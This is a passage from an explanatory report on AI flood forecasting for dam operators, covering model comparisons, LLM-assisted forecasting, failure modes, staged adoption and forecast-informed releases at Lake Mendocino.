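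The gain also depended on the basin, which suggests that region is part of the explanation. FHNN's advantage over the LSTM that used river readings was largest in cold, dry basins and in those where little of the rain and snow reaches the river. In the basin where only 15% does, FHNN scored 0.64 and the LSTM 0.48. In another, where 47% does, they scored 0.86 and 0.83. Ghosh and colleagues' explanation is that where soil, plants and snow hold back most of the water, a forecast depends more on what happened weeks or months ago. FHNN might therefore have a much smaller advantage on a wet Californian river, where water from a winter storm runs off quickly.

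The quality of the forecasters' own model may matter just as much. In the same test, the NWS model scored 0.53 without a forecaster's corrections. (The calculation differed slightly, since Ghosh and colleagues averaged FHNN's score over its seven-day forecasts but gave the NWS model one overall score.) Four basins, where the NWS model scored between 0.13 and 0.24, account for about three-quarters of the 0.26 gap between it and FHNN. On the other ten, FHNN's average advantage was only about 0.09. A forecaster who starts from a model that scores 0.13 has a lot to fix by hand, and correcting today's flow doesn't fix the model's behaviour two days from now. That would produce the pattern McEachran and colleagues found, with forecasters ahead at first and behind later. It would also fit the example of the two corrections above, where the model matches the river now but may be badly wrong tomorrow.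 Confirming this would require comparing the official forecasts with the uncorrected model at each lead time.

Storm type is a weaker explanation. Large Pacific storms are generally easier to forecast days ahead than summer thunderstorms in the Midwest, which should help Californian forecasters. But the AI models in California were given the true rainfall and still performed worse than the forecasters, so easier storms alone can't explain the result.

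The choice of events and the scoring could also contribute, but the published results don't show how much. Tran and colleagues scored flood alerts as well as general accuracy. McEachran and colleagues report more accurate predictions, but tests of Google's model showed that greater accuracy doesn't always mean catching more floods. FHNN's six-hour steps can also blur a short peak on a small river. The most useful next study would run FHNN at the 50 Californian and Nevadan locations, with the rainfall forecasts available at the time, and score it by Tran and colleagues' rules.

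Each result also favours the approach its team was already developing. McEachran and colleagues built FHNN, while Tran and several co-authors had built a hybrid of AI and a process-based model and had publicly criticised the use of AI alone for floods. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence, though the teams' involvement is no reason to dismiss either result.

For now, the evidence best supports the view that the two studies disagree because of their basins and models, both the AI model and the one the forecaster starts from. A dam operator deciding on a release two days ahead would get opposite advice from them, and so has to look at the local record. US operators are fairly well placed to do this because the NWS instruction recommends that centres archive all the forecasts they issue, along with the rainfall forecasts behind them. A tester can then give an AI model the same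 rainfall forecasts and compare its results with the centre's forecasts for past floods.

### Ways to divide the work

A forecaster in the loop examines and adjusts the forecast as a normal part of producing it. The NWS works this way now, and the Californian result is a strong argument for continuing to do so. But manual adjustment is labour-intensive and hard to scale up in an emergency, as the University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026) points out. When 30 rivers rise at once and forecasts matter most, the forecaster has less time for each river.

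With a forecaster over the loop, the system issues forecasts automatically and the forecaster intervenes only when necessary. One forecaster can cover many more rivers this way, but knowing when to intervene is difficult. Someone who has spent the morning correcting a model knows roughly what is wrong with it, while a supervisor may see only a plausible curve. A centre could help by running its process-based model alongside the AI and alerting the forecaster when the two differ by more than a set amount. This wouldn't catch errors that both models share, such as those caused by a bad rainfall forecast.

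The Midwestern result suggests dividing the work by lead time, with the forecaster concentrating on the first day and the network supplying the rest. If the forecaster's model gives 500 cubic metres per second at hour 18 and the network gives 620, switching between them at that hour would create a jump in the forecast that doesn't reflect a change in the river. Shifting the weight gradually from the forecaster's model to the network, say between hours 12 and 24, would avoid this. A large gap between the two forecasts in that period would still be a reason to check them more closely.

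In March 2026 the Minnesota team was still working to make FHNN operational. According to the university's announcement, the approach predicts floods more accurately than current methods used across the United States, without manual adjustment. But in its paper, the team found that human forecasters did better for the first 12 to 18 hours, when a warning is often most urgent.

FHNN may be most immediately useful on rivers that have no official forecast. Ghosh and colleagues write that process-based models often need at least five years of river records for reliable calibration, but a town may have paid for a gauge for only a year or two. They first trained FHNN on the output of a lightly calibrated NWS model, then on two years of measurements. It scored 0.77, almost the same as with ten years of measurements and well above the 0.58 it scored with two years of measurements alone.

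### Letting AI correct a process-based model

AI can also take over some of the correcting. The National Water Model is NOAA's process-based model for rivers across the entire United States. Tran, Ivanov and colleagues trained a neural network called Errorcastnet on the model's past simulations and the matching observations, so that it could predict the model's errors. The hybrid forecast is, in essence,

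corrected flow = process-based flow + predicted error

According to the American Geophysical Union's press release *AI boosts National Weather Model flood prediction accuracy sixfold* (2025), a hybrid of AI and the National Water Model was four to six times more accurate than the National Water Model alone. The AI network separates errors it can reduce from those it can't, such as errors caused by incomplete data. The researchers argue that the process-based model should be kept because landscapes differ and a forecast has to account for the physical processes that dominate in each. They also report that Google's model on its own generally underpredicted floods.

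The hybrid's success shows that many of the National Water Model's errors follow a pattern. The sixfold figure compares the hybrid with an uncorrected national model, so it isn't evidence that the hybrid would beat a River Forecast Center. A learned correction also depends on future errors resembling past ones. If a fire strips a hillside or a dam's operating rules change, the national model may start making errors that were absent from the training data.

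A hybrid could also correct an error that a forecaster has already fixed by hand. Suppose the hydrological model forecasts 800 cubic metres per second when the true flow will be 1,000. A forecaster sees that the model's soil is too dry and corrects it, which raises the forecast to 1,000. If the network learned from uncorrected runs, it may still add its usual 200, giving 1,200. An office that uses both corrections needs to decide which comes first, and to train the network on the same kind of model runs that it will correct in use.

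### Language models that follow forecasters' rules

More recently, in *Community HydroAgent*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to write down the forecaster's judgement. They built a system in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, follows written forecasting procedures. The language model interprets the situation and estimates how large the flood is likely to be, while a process-based model calculates the river's flow.

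The system sorts past floods into five size classes in advance and calibrates a separate set of model parameters for each. When a storm approaches, it scores past floods for similarity on rainfall, soil wetness and other conditions, using weights chosen by working forecasters on the team. The language model uses the five closest matches and the written rules to estimate likely ranges for the flood's peak and total volume. The software then runs the process-based model with all five parameter sets. Among the simulations that fall within both ranges, it picks the one whose volume is closest to the middle of the volume range. A forecaster must approve the estimated ranges, the chosen simulation and the warning decision before the system moves on.

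For a March 2022 flood on Oregon's South Yamhill River, the language model predicted a peak between 220 and 330 cubic metres per second, and the actual peak was 294. The range led the software to switch parameter sets, which cut the error in the forecast peak from about 15% to about 1%.

Over 14 floods on that river, the ranges contained the true peak 10 times and the true volume 11 times, allowing a 5% margin. To test the language model's contribution, Yang and colleagues replaced its range with the full spread of the five similar floods. The median Kling–Gupta efficiency, another river-model score on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 to 0.68. In a larger test on 129 floods with five language models, the medians were between 0.72 and 0.75 with a language model and 0.66 without. The language model's narrower range therefore seems to help on this river.

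The method didn't transfer well to other basins. On the Smith River in California, the ranges contained 12 of 21 peaks, and using them to choose the parameters made the typical forecast worse. On the Mission River in semi-arid Texas, the ranges contained none of the eight peaks. Yang and colleagues conclude that each basin needs its own rules, weights and suitable hydrological model. An experienced forecaster must therefore still supply the rules for each new basin.

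The system was also weakest on the largest floods. Across the five language models, the ranges contained the peak in only 27% to 53% of floods in the top size class. The largest flood on record, in 1996, peaked at 1,326 cubic metres per second, nearly twice the next largest. The method relies on similar past floods, and there were none for this one. Every language model underestimated its peak.

The system also doesn't always produce the same forecast for the same storm. Yang and colleagues ran each of the 14 floods ten times with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The system chose the same parameters every time for half of the floods. In two of the ten runs for one of the others, it chose a set meant for much larger floods, and the score fell from 0.67 to slightly below zero. Newer language models didn't clearly help. In September 2026, eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra, had typical scores between 0.67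 and 0.80, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.4.

These tests used historical storms, compared the system with simpler versions of itself rather than with official forecasts, and didn't measure whether the three approvals catch mistakes. The system's written record is still useful. A colleague may never learn why an experienced forecaster raised the soil moisture in a model, but this system records which past floods it used, which rules it applied and what range it chose. An office could use these records to train new staff, or to check after a flood whether a rule improved or worsened the forecast. Yang and colleagues next want to test the system during real flood seasons, when forecasters have little time and the rainfall forecast may be wrong.

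## How AI forecasts fail in operation and what to fall back on

Tests on past floods leave out much of what can go wrong in operation. The weather forecast may have errors that were absent from the river model's training data, the flood may be larger than any on record, an upstream dam may open its gates, or a river gauge may wash away. The forecast usually still arrives on time with its normal smooth curve, so the people on shift need other ways to notice that something is wrong.

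### Live weather that differs from the training data

If live weather forecasts for a basin tend to be wetter than the reanalysis used in training, the extra rain will make the river model predict more flow. ECMWF's AIFL team measured the mismatch in daily rainfall for about 2,000 basins. It was typically 4.5% of the average rain on a wet day, but it was above 12% in a tenth of the basins and reached 64% in the worst.

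AIFL reached a median Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) of 0.66 when trained in two stages, first on reanalysis and then on real forecasts, compared with 0.65 when trained on forecasts alone and 0.60 when the two were mixed at random. On New Zealand's Hokitika River, the second stage removed a persistent overestimate of flow. But the second stage lowered KGE by more than 0.1 in 23% of basins and raised it by more than 0.1 in only 18%. The average still improved because the gains in the worst basins were very large. An operator should therefore check how the second stage changed the score at their own dam.

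The second stage also used only day-ahead forecasts, while the live model runs ten days ahead. With ten-day-ahead weather forecasts, median KGE fell to 0.22, almost entirely because the simulated river rose and fell at the wrong times. The average flow and its variability stayed about right. A ten-day forecast can therefore look as convincing as a one-day forecast but put the flood on the wrong day.

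During a shift, the clearest sign of a failing forecast is disagreement between successive runs. AIFL predicted the Storm Henk flood in Belgium six days ahead, but its run of 27 December, a week before the peak, missed the flood because the weather forecast predicted too little rain, too late. Plotting the last few runs together makes such jumps visible. Staff should also log each day's forecast against the measured flow. If the forecasts are consistently too high or consistently too low for weeks, the cause is probably a mismatch that someone can correct.

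### Floods larger than any in the training data

An ordinary LSTM has a highest possible forecast, however much rain falls. Its last step multiplies a set of internal numbers, *h*, by fixed weights, *w*, and adds them up:

flow = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Each *h* lies between −1 and 1, so the predicted flow can never exceed *b* plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training sets the weights, so it also determines this limit.

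In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated the highest runoff that an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss basins could predict. It was 73 millimetres a day, although 66 daily values in the training data were higher, the highest being 183. When they fed the model artificial storms, its predictions never exceeded 60 millimetres a day, even with 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days. In a basin of 100 square kilometres, the forecast would never exceed 69 cubic metres per second, while the river could reach 212.

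The model's predictions stayed below its ceiling partly because of its gates. In one-day storms, the input gate often kept the new rain out of the model's state, or the forget gate discarded what was already there. In the three basins with the most runoff, a 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than a 50-year storm, but the model predicted only 6% more flow. A hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the coefficients of a process-based model, predicted 51% more flow, which is closer to what hydrologists expect because soaked ground sheds a larger share of the rain.

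Baste and colleagues changed only the rainfall, not temperature or sunshine, so the storms weren't fully realistic. But the ordinary test on real weather didn't reveal the problem, because there the LSTM had a higher median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency than the hybrid, 0.84 against 0.79. A larger network trained on US rivers as well could predict up to 110 millimetres a day, which is better but still below the maximum of 299 in its training data.

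*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of physical tests for river models, found similar flattening in a released LSTM from the same line as Google's 2024 model. The tests added storms up to ten times the largest in the test record. The LSTM turned only 35 of the 526 millimetres of extra rain into runoff, although the soil in the test basin could hold just 320 millimetres. A simple model that conserves water released at least 56% of the extra rain. The inputs were improvised and described an average basin, so this result doesn't show how Google's live system would behave.

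Building physics into the model seems to help with rare floods. In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) compared their own hybrid model, which includes physics, with an hourly LSTM. Their overall scores were similar, but in floods above the 100-year level the LSTM typically misjudged the peak by 59%, and the hybrid's error was about a third smaller. The two models used different rainfall records, so the design may not account for the whole difference.

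AI substitutes for hydraulic models can fail in the same way. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) trained one for the Mississippi below Vicksburg on part of the data from 2002 and 2008 and kept the rest for internal checks, as is normal. That model failed badly on the record 2011 flood, but a version trained on all the data from those two years did not fail in this way. After finishing the checks, a supplier should usually retrain the model on all the data before delivering it.

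### Record-breaking weather

The AI weather models that supply the rainfall forecasts may also struggle with record-breaking events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several of these models on heat, cold and wind more extreme than any in their training data. ECMWF's physics-based forecast was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit at each location.

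*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles instead of single forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion for record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI ensembles still scored better overall on extremes.

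Much of the disagreement comes from what a single forecast represents. A deterministic AI model trained to minimise squared error tends to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If nine of ten equally likely outcomes bring 40 millimetres of rain and the tenth brings 240, the average is 60, which hides the dangerous case. A single physics-based run shows one possible outcome, which can be extreme. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI models' errors on record-breaking events were mostly misses and the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms, so which model does better depends on how heavily the score penalises each error. Zhang also co-wrote the earlier study, which makes this explanation of its result more persuasive.

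None of these three studies tested rain, which matters most for rivers. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested rain forecasts for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that cause many West Coast floods. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, placed heavy rain more accurately than two US physics-based systems for up to ten days. The AI models overpredicted the heaviest rain at short lead times and underpredicted it by day ten, while the physics-based systems were too dry throughout. The true gap may be smaller, because the physics-based systems' day-ahead correlation was below 0.13, which is oddly low for forecasts that put the rain band in roughly the right place in the paper's own example. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) found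 that GraphCast also predicted too few of the most extreme rain events in the Indian monsoon.

The practical approach for a dam operator is to run the river model on an ensemble of forecasts, preferably both AI and physics-based, and to look at the wettest forecasts as well as those in the middle of the range.

When a river model is near the highest flow it can predict, its forecast peak hardly changes even if the rain forecast jumps. Before using the model, the operator should run artificial storms through it, as Baste and colleagues did, and record the highest flow it produces. A forecast above, say, 80% of that flow would then be a signal to switch to a hybrid or process-based model. The operator can also compare the volume of rain with the volume of water in the flow forecast. If 200 millimetres of rain falls on 500 square kilometres, that is 100 million cubic metres of water. If the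 ground is already soaked and the forecast accounts for only 20 million, the operator should ask where the rest will go.

### Upstream dams and diversions

A model that predicts river flow from rainfall can't predict another operator's decision to open a gate. Google Research assumes that a basin's attributes stay the same and normally uses no real-time data from governments. The model's inputs may therefore show that a basin contains reservoirs but not that one of them began releasing water this morning. Google's separate flash-flood model doesn't cover floods from dam or levee failures.

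Process-based models often have the same gap. In one HydroTuring test, the testers withdrew 380 millimetres of water from a basin over ten years, as a city or irrigation district might. Of 27 models, most of them process-based, 20 showed no change in their water budgets.

On shift, this fault looks different from a weather error. The measured flow steps up or down without rain, and the forecast is then wrong by about the same amount hour after hour. The best safeguard is to forecast only the part of the basin below the upstream dam and add that dam's planned release:

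inflow now = upstream release one travel time ago + local inflow now

If the upstream dam raises its release from 100 to 300 cubic metres per second at noon and the water takes six hours to arrive, the downstream operator should add 200 cubic metres per second to the inflow forecast from 6 p.m. This requires a data feed or a phone call, and an agreement about who reports changes at night.

Developers can also give the model dam releases as an input. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) experimented with this for an LSTM in southern Africa. In *Use of Machine Learning in the Aquatic Sciences*, Steele (2026) describes a tool for a Colorado reservoir that forecasts water temperature seven days ahead and shows staff how changing water deliveries would affect it. Temperature is easier to forecast than a flood, but the same design would let a dam operator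 enter an upstream release and see its effect.

### Gauges and data feeds lost during a flood

Floods can destroy gauges, cut power and break communications just when forecasters most need readings. Some models can still produce a forecast when inputs are missing. Google's model passes each weather source through a separate small network, then combines whichever sources have arrived. In training, each value carries a marker showing whether it is real or a placeholder. But a reader who sees only the forecast curve can't tell if, for example, the satellite rainfall data stopped arriving two hours ago.

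Losing the river gauge may harm forecasts more, given how much recent river readings improved the LSTM in the Midwestern tests. A model that relies on those readings could do worse without them than a model that never had them, unless its developers included gaps in its training data.

The July 2025 flood in the Texas Hill Country shows that forecasters may lack gauge readings even when no gauge has failed. Overnight rain drove the Guadalupe River from low flow to a destructive crest within hours. According to Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, the rain fell on small, steep basins along an unmonitored branch.

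A gauge stuck on one value is harder to spot than one that has stopped reporting. AIFL's developers removed river records in which more than 90% of consecutive readings were identical, and a control room can run a similar check live, with an alarm that sounds when a reading stays constant through heavy rain. The display should also show the age of every input beside the forecast. Before the flood season, the operator can rerun hindcasts of the largest local floods without the main gauge's data to see how much worse they become.

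If the inflow gauge fails, the reservoir itself can serve as one. Rearranging the storage equation gives

inflow = release + change in storage

If a lake of 10 square kilometres rises 9 centimetres in an hour, it has gained 900,000 cubic metres of water, an average of 250 cubic metres per second. If the dam is releasing 400 cubic metres per second, the inflow is about 650. Wind and waves make readings over short periods noisy, and this way of estimating inflow can't predict future inflow. But it needs only a level sensor and a reliable record of gate openings.

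### Changes of model version

A supplier can replace a model overnight without visibly changing the display. For example, an operator may have approved Google's river model based on peer-reviewed scores for the previous version.

The new version can be better on average but worse at a particular dam. When AIFL's entire training was repeated from different random starting points, the median KGE stayed between 0.66 and 0.67, but a typical basin's score varied by about 0.05 between runs. HydroTuring found larger changes among five versions of a network that conserves water by design, saved at different points in training. All five balanced their water budgets, but one failed two of the other tests and another failed six. The worst version predicted less runoff from the same storm when the basin was wetter.

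A change in the weather model that feeds the river model can have the same effect, even if the river model itself stays the same. Staff may notice only that the errors have been different since a certain date. They can't trace the cause unless every forecast records the version numbers of both models. A contract should require notice of any change and a period in which the old and new versions both run. The operator can then test the new version on a fixed set of local floods and artificial storms before accepting it. HydroTuring lets users add private tests, which a supplier can't tune its model to pass.

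### When the gates fail

Some failures have nothing to do with the forecast. In August 2023, the Braskereidfoss dam on Norway's Glomma River failed during Storm Hans. The generators had stopped early that day after a power grid fault, according to the operator's statement in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Dam in Norway partially bursts after days of heavy rain*. Water that would have gone through the turbines had to pass through the gates. PBS's *Dam in Norway partially bursts after days of heavy rain* reported that the gates should have opened automatically when too much water built up, but didn't. The authorities had evacuated nearby communities before the dam began to fail.

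*Braskereidfoss kraftverk*, the operator Hafslund Kraft's later application to rebuild, describes water flowing over the dam and into both power stations before the dam gave way. *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023), Hafslund Eco's report to the Norwegian regulator, confirms that the embankment failed on 9 August. The press accounts of the gates date from the first days after the failure, so they are better evidence for the sequence of events than for the root cause.

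Even a perfect inflow forecast wouldn't have opened those gates, though it might have been a reason to have staff beside them. The storage equation helps to distinguish forecast errors from gate faults. If measured inflow is far above the forecast, the forecast is wrong. If inflow is as expected but the reservoir is rising faster than it should, the water isn't leaving at the rate the control system reports, and someone has to go and look at the gates. Gate faults also require different safeguards, which a dam needs just as much after it adopts AI forecasts: backup power, a way to open the gates by hand, and a level alarm that doesn't depend on the control system.

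### Bringing a tool into service

A cautious operator would increase a new forecast's influence in stages. The criteria below are a starting point, and operators would have to set the figures for each dam.

| Stage | What the forecast may affect | When to move on | When to stop or step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindcast test | Nothing | It beats the current forecast in local floods at the lead time the dam needs, and copes with artificial storms and missing gauges | It does well only when given the rain that actually fell |
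| Parallel running | Nothing; staff log it beside the current forecast | After at least one flood season, live errors are close to those in the hindcasts | Live errors are clearly larger, or forecasts often arrive late |
| Limited use | Crew rosters, power schedules, and releases small enough that the dam could afford to lose the water | Staff have used it in several high flows and practised working without it | It misses a flood that the current forecast caught |
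| Full use | Any release that the operating manual allows | Yearly review | A new version, missing inputs, or a forecast near the model's ceiling |

Parallel running is the only stage that tests the live data feeds without putting anyone at risk. Before the outcome is known, staff should record each forecast and the release they would have made based on it. Otherwise they will tend to remember the forecasts that came true.

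One season seldom has enough floods to show that a model is reliable. A model that badly misses one flood in ten has a 59% chance of going five floods without a bad miss. The operator would need 29 floods in a row without a bad miss to be 95% sure that the true rate was below one in ten. Pooling results from several dams helps, although ten dams hit by the same storm don't provide ten independent tests. The decision to allow limited use should therefore depend on how much damage a mistake would do, as well as on the record so far.

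Operators should write the rules for withdrawing an AI forecast before they need them, and the shift supervisor should be able to apply them without asking permission. Returning the tool to service can wait until daytime, after someone has analysed the problem. A sensible fallback is the official river forecast or a locally calibrated process-based model, which should run all the time so that it is up to date when staff need it. If that fails too, staff can calculate inflow from the reservoir level and follow the release rules in the operating manual that depend only on present conditions, though these rules may waste water or space reserved for floods. Staff also have to practise the switch, because a crew that has used the AI forecast every day for three years may have forgotten how to work without it.

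### HydroForecast and the December 2025 floods

The US Bureau of Reclamation is running a large trial of HydroForecast, an AI forecast from the company Upstream Tech. *Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions*, a conference poster by Read, Frans and colleagues from the company and Reclamation, describes the trial. Reclamation chose the tool after a prize competition in 2020–21 and now receives forecasts for 20 sites in 13 basins, hourly for the next ten days and daily for up to a year ahead. The poster already lists flood control and power scheduling among the uses, but the evaluation was due to take place over the following two years, so Reclamation is using the forecasts for some decisions before it has finished testing them.

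In December 2025, after months of drought, a series of atmospheric rivers brought record flooding to the Pacific Northwest. According to the poster, forecasts a week ahead showed inflows above the storage capacity of one reservoir and a serious flood risk downstream. Upstream Tech's *Integrating and evaluating AI forecasts for Bureau of Reclamation* (2026) claims that forecasts gave this warning a week ahead at both the Bumping and Rimrock reservoirs, but the poster shows forecasts for Bumping from only two days ahead. The poster also reports that two US weather forecasts, GFS and GEFS, underpredicted the total rain, while forecasts from ECMWF and a third US model came closer, which supports using several weather sources.

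The most striking figures come only from the vendor, Upstream Tech. In an account published by Water Power Magazine, the company reports that HydroForecast identified peaks up to ten days ahead at several customers' sites, four days earlier than the Northwest River Forecast Center. At one unnamed site, its peak forecast was 35% more accurate, or about 815 cubic feet per second (23 cubic metres per second) closer to the measured flow. At another, the improvement was about 75%.

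If the 35% refers to the size of the error, the official forecast missed by about 66 cubic metres per second and HydroForecast by about 43. Even with the smaller error, an operator would have needed a safety margin. The account covers only sites where a flood came and omits how often HydroForecast gave a similar warning ten days ahead and no flood followed, so readers can't judge how far to trust such a warning. The two sites may also be unrepresentative, because a vendor with many customers can pick those where it did best.

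Alden Keefe Sampson, the company's chief technology officer, argues that training on rivers around the world lets the model handle floods with no local precedent. Baste and colleagues' results partly support this, because a larger and more varied training set raised their LSTM's limit, though it stayed below the largest floods in the data. Sampson also says that operators could rely on the tool in December because they were already familiar with it. The operators combined it with other data, revised their reservoir plans after each update, and had help from the company's hydrologists, so their results can't be credited to the model alone.

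Reclamation's evaluation could settle much of this if the agency publishes every forecast for all 20 sites, including the false alarms, alongside the official forecasts issued at the same time.

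## Turning a forecast into a reservoir release

A dam operator who accepts an inflow forecast still has to decide how much water to release. At most large federal dams in the United States, the operating manual ties releases to the season and the current water level, and operators use forecasts only informally, if at all. The best-documented alternative is forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) at Lake Mendocino in northern California, where the operating rules let operators adjust releases based on a forecast.

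### Lake Mendocino

The old rule curve let Lake Mendocino hold 111,000 acre-feet of water in summer but only 68,400 in winter. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) The Army Corps of Engineers manages the flood space above the winter limit, and Sonoma Water, the local supply agency, manages the water below it (Malasavage, 2022, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO) Lake Mendocino WCM Update and Beyond*).

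Late in 2012, storms pushed Lake Mendocino above its winter limit. The Corps released the excess to restore the flood space, as the manual required, and a drought followed. *Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino* (Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues, 2019) compares water years 2012 and 2013, each of which began the previous October. About the same amount of water arrived in both years, but at different times, and the lake ended up with very different amounts in storage. The researchers asked whether the Corps could have kept some of the water it released.

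The Corps approved temporary departures from the manual, starting in the winter of 2018–19, to test forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) at Lake Mendocino. Water year 2020 was the third driest in 127 years, and FIRO left the lake with 19% more water at the end of winter, a gain of more than 11,000 acre-feet, according to *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020). That water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021, according to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*. The Corps approved a new manual in October 2025, and Sonoma Water reports that storage was 20% higher in the first year under it.

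Forecasts of incoming storms have also led operators to release water. They emptied the extra space five times in water year 2025, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a presentation by two Corps researchers (Talbot and Yeates, 2026).

These gains were estimated by comparing the real lake with a calculation of what would have happened under the old rules. Some of the figures come from the agency that receives the water, but they are still fairly convincing because the calculation is mostly bookkeeping. The trials are much weaker evidence about floods. Sonoma Water reports no increase in downstream flooding over seven years, but a 100-year flood had only about a 7% chance of occurring in that time.

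Under the new manual, operators may keep up to 11,650 acre-feet (14 million cubic metres) of water in what is legally still flood space, based on the National Weather Service's five-day deterministic forecast, according to the public notice of the draft, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025). Corps operators keep full control and decide whether to store the extra water. Sonoma Water runs an ensemble-based tool at least once a day in winter and spring, and several times a day in large storms, but uses it only to recommend releases to the Corps.

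Operators need roughly five days' notice. Talbot and Yeates allow two days to release the extra water and one to three more for it to flow past Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream, before the storm's own runoff arrives. Releasing 11,650 acre-feet in two days requires a flow of about 2,900 cubic feet per second (83 cubic metres per second), which is below the dam's usual limit of 4,000. Operators of a dam with smaller outlets, or with towns further downstream, would need a forecast with a longer lead time.

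### The Corps's rules on forecasts

Corps policy has gradually moved towards using forecasts. Under a 2016 regulation, operators could use them in planning but had to base actual releases on observed conditions as far as practicable. Talbot and Yeates point out that the regulation didn't define how a forecast could change a release. A law passed in 2024 requires the Corps to include FIRO "to the maximum extent practicable" whenever it updates the manual of a reservoir it owns, operates or regulates for floods.

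An operator can't legally use FIRO at a dam until the Corps has evaluated it in an update to the dam's manual. A Corps statement on DVIDS, the US military's media service, explains this requirement for two reservoirs in California. Assessing whether FIRO would work at a dam takes two to four years. In July 2026 the Corps was still preparing guidance on how to do these assessments, with the guidance due later that year.

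Talbot and Yeates call Lake Mendocino's manual the first to include FIRO formally, but Folsom Lake, which the Bureau of Reclamation operates, could also be considered first. *Forecast-Informed Flood Management* (Field, 2020) describes how the agencies responsible for Folsom had already redefined its flood rules in terms of forecast runoff.

Success at these lakes doesn't guarantee success elsewhere in the country. Talbot and Yeates's national map shows that heavy-rain forecasts are most skilful on the West Coast and less skilful in the central and southeastern states.

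### One forecast or many

Jasperse and colleagues tested four possible sets of rules for Lake Mendocino, using hindcasts for 1985 to 2017 and eight artificial floods at the 200- and 500-year levels. Three of the sets used a 15-day ensemble forecast, and the fourth used a single five-day forecast.

| Rule | Extra storage allowed | Gain in median storage on 10 May | Change in 100-year spill | Hydropower |
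|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Forecast Operations (EFO) | No fixed winter limit | 27% | −61% | −13% |
| Hybrid EFO | Up to 80,050 acre-feet in midwinter | 15% | −79% | about +4% |
| Modified Hybrid EFO | As Hybrid, but refilling from 15 February | 20% | −80% | about +4% |
| Five-day deterministic | 11,000 acre-feet above the rule curve | 18% | −61% | about +4% |

The spill column shows the change in flow over the dam's ungated emergency spillway in a 100-year event. All four rules reduced that flow and stored more water, because operators could lower the lake before a large storm. Flood damage downstream hardly changed, since most of the floodwater there comes from land below the dam.

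Under the five-day rule, the lake may hold 11,000 acre-feet more than the rule curve while the forecast inflow for the next five days is below 15,000 acre-feet. If the forecast exceeds 15,000 acre-feet, operators lower the lake to the rule curve, and if it exceeds 20,000, they lower it to 10,000 acre-feet below the curve. They raise the lake again only when the forecast has dropped 3,000 acre-feet below the trigger, so that small changes in the forecast don't make them alternate between levels.

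With triggers like these, the effect of a forecast error depends on whether it puts the forecast on the wrong side of a trigger. A forecast that is 20% too low doesn't change the release if the true inflow is 10,000 acre-feet. But if the true inflow is 18,000, the forecast is 14,400, and the operators keep 11,000 acre-feet that they should have released. A test of the forecast should therefore count how often it falls on the wrong side of each trigger.

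The assessment's committee preferred Modified Hybrid EFO, partly because it accounts for uncertainty. The Corps chose a single forecast for the manual, although the 11,650 acre-feet of extra space match the Hybrid option. It may have done so because a rule with one forecast is easier to write down and to check afterwards. However, the test of the single-forecast rule was less realistic. The Weather Service hadn't kept its five-day forecasts for the whole period, so Corps engineers approximated them from the ensemble, using its average or the value that three-quarters of its members stay below. The second method builds in a safety margin that a real single forecast may lack.

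### How Ensemble Forecast Operations works

Chris Delaney, an engineer at Sonoma Water, began developing EFO in 2015 as a personal research project, according to CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir* (2020), a summary from the Scripps research centre involved in FIRO. The version in the California Department of Water Resources' *FIRO-MAR Operations with 1-to-7-day Synthetic Ensemble Forecast* (2025), a conference presentation, is the easiest to follow by hand. It rests on one formula:

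release = (forecast inflow + storage − storage limit) / lead time

This is the steady release that would leave the reservoir at its limit at the end of the period. A negative result means no release is needed.

1. For every member of the ensemble, calculate the release for each lead time from one to seven days, using the total inflow over that period.
2. For each lead time, rank the members' releases from smallest to largest.
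3. Choose one release for each lead time from the risk tolerance curve, which sets the accepted chance of exceeding the storage limit. A tolerance of 30% means choosing the release that 70% of the members don't exceed.
4. Take the largest of the chosen releases.
5. Reduce it if the river downstream can't safely carry that much.

Suppose an ensemble of ten forecasts gives these required releases for day four, in cubic feet per second: 2,000, 3,500, 4,800, 6,000, 7,200, 8,300, 9,000, 10,500, 13,000 and 17,000. With a tolerance of 30%, the release can be too small in up to three forecasts, so the operator would choose 9,000, which keeps the reservoir within its limit in the other seven. With a tolerance of 3%, the operator would choose 17,000, because even one forecast in ten is more than 3%.

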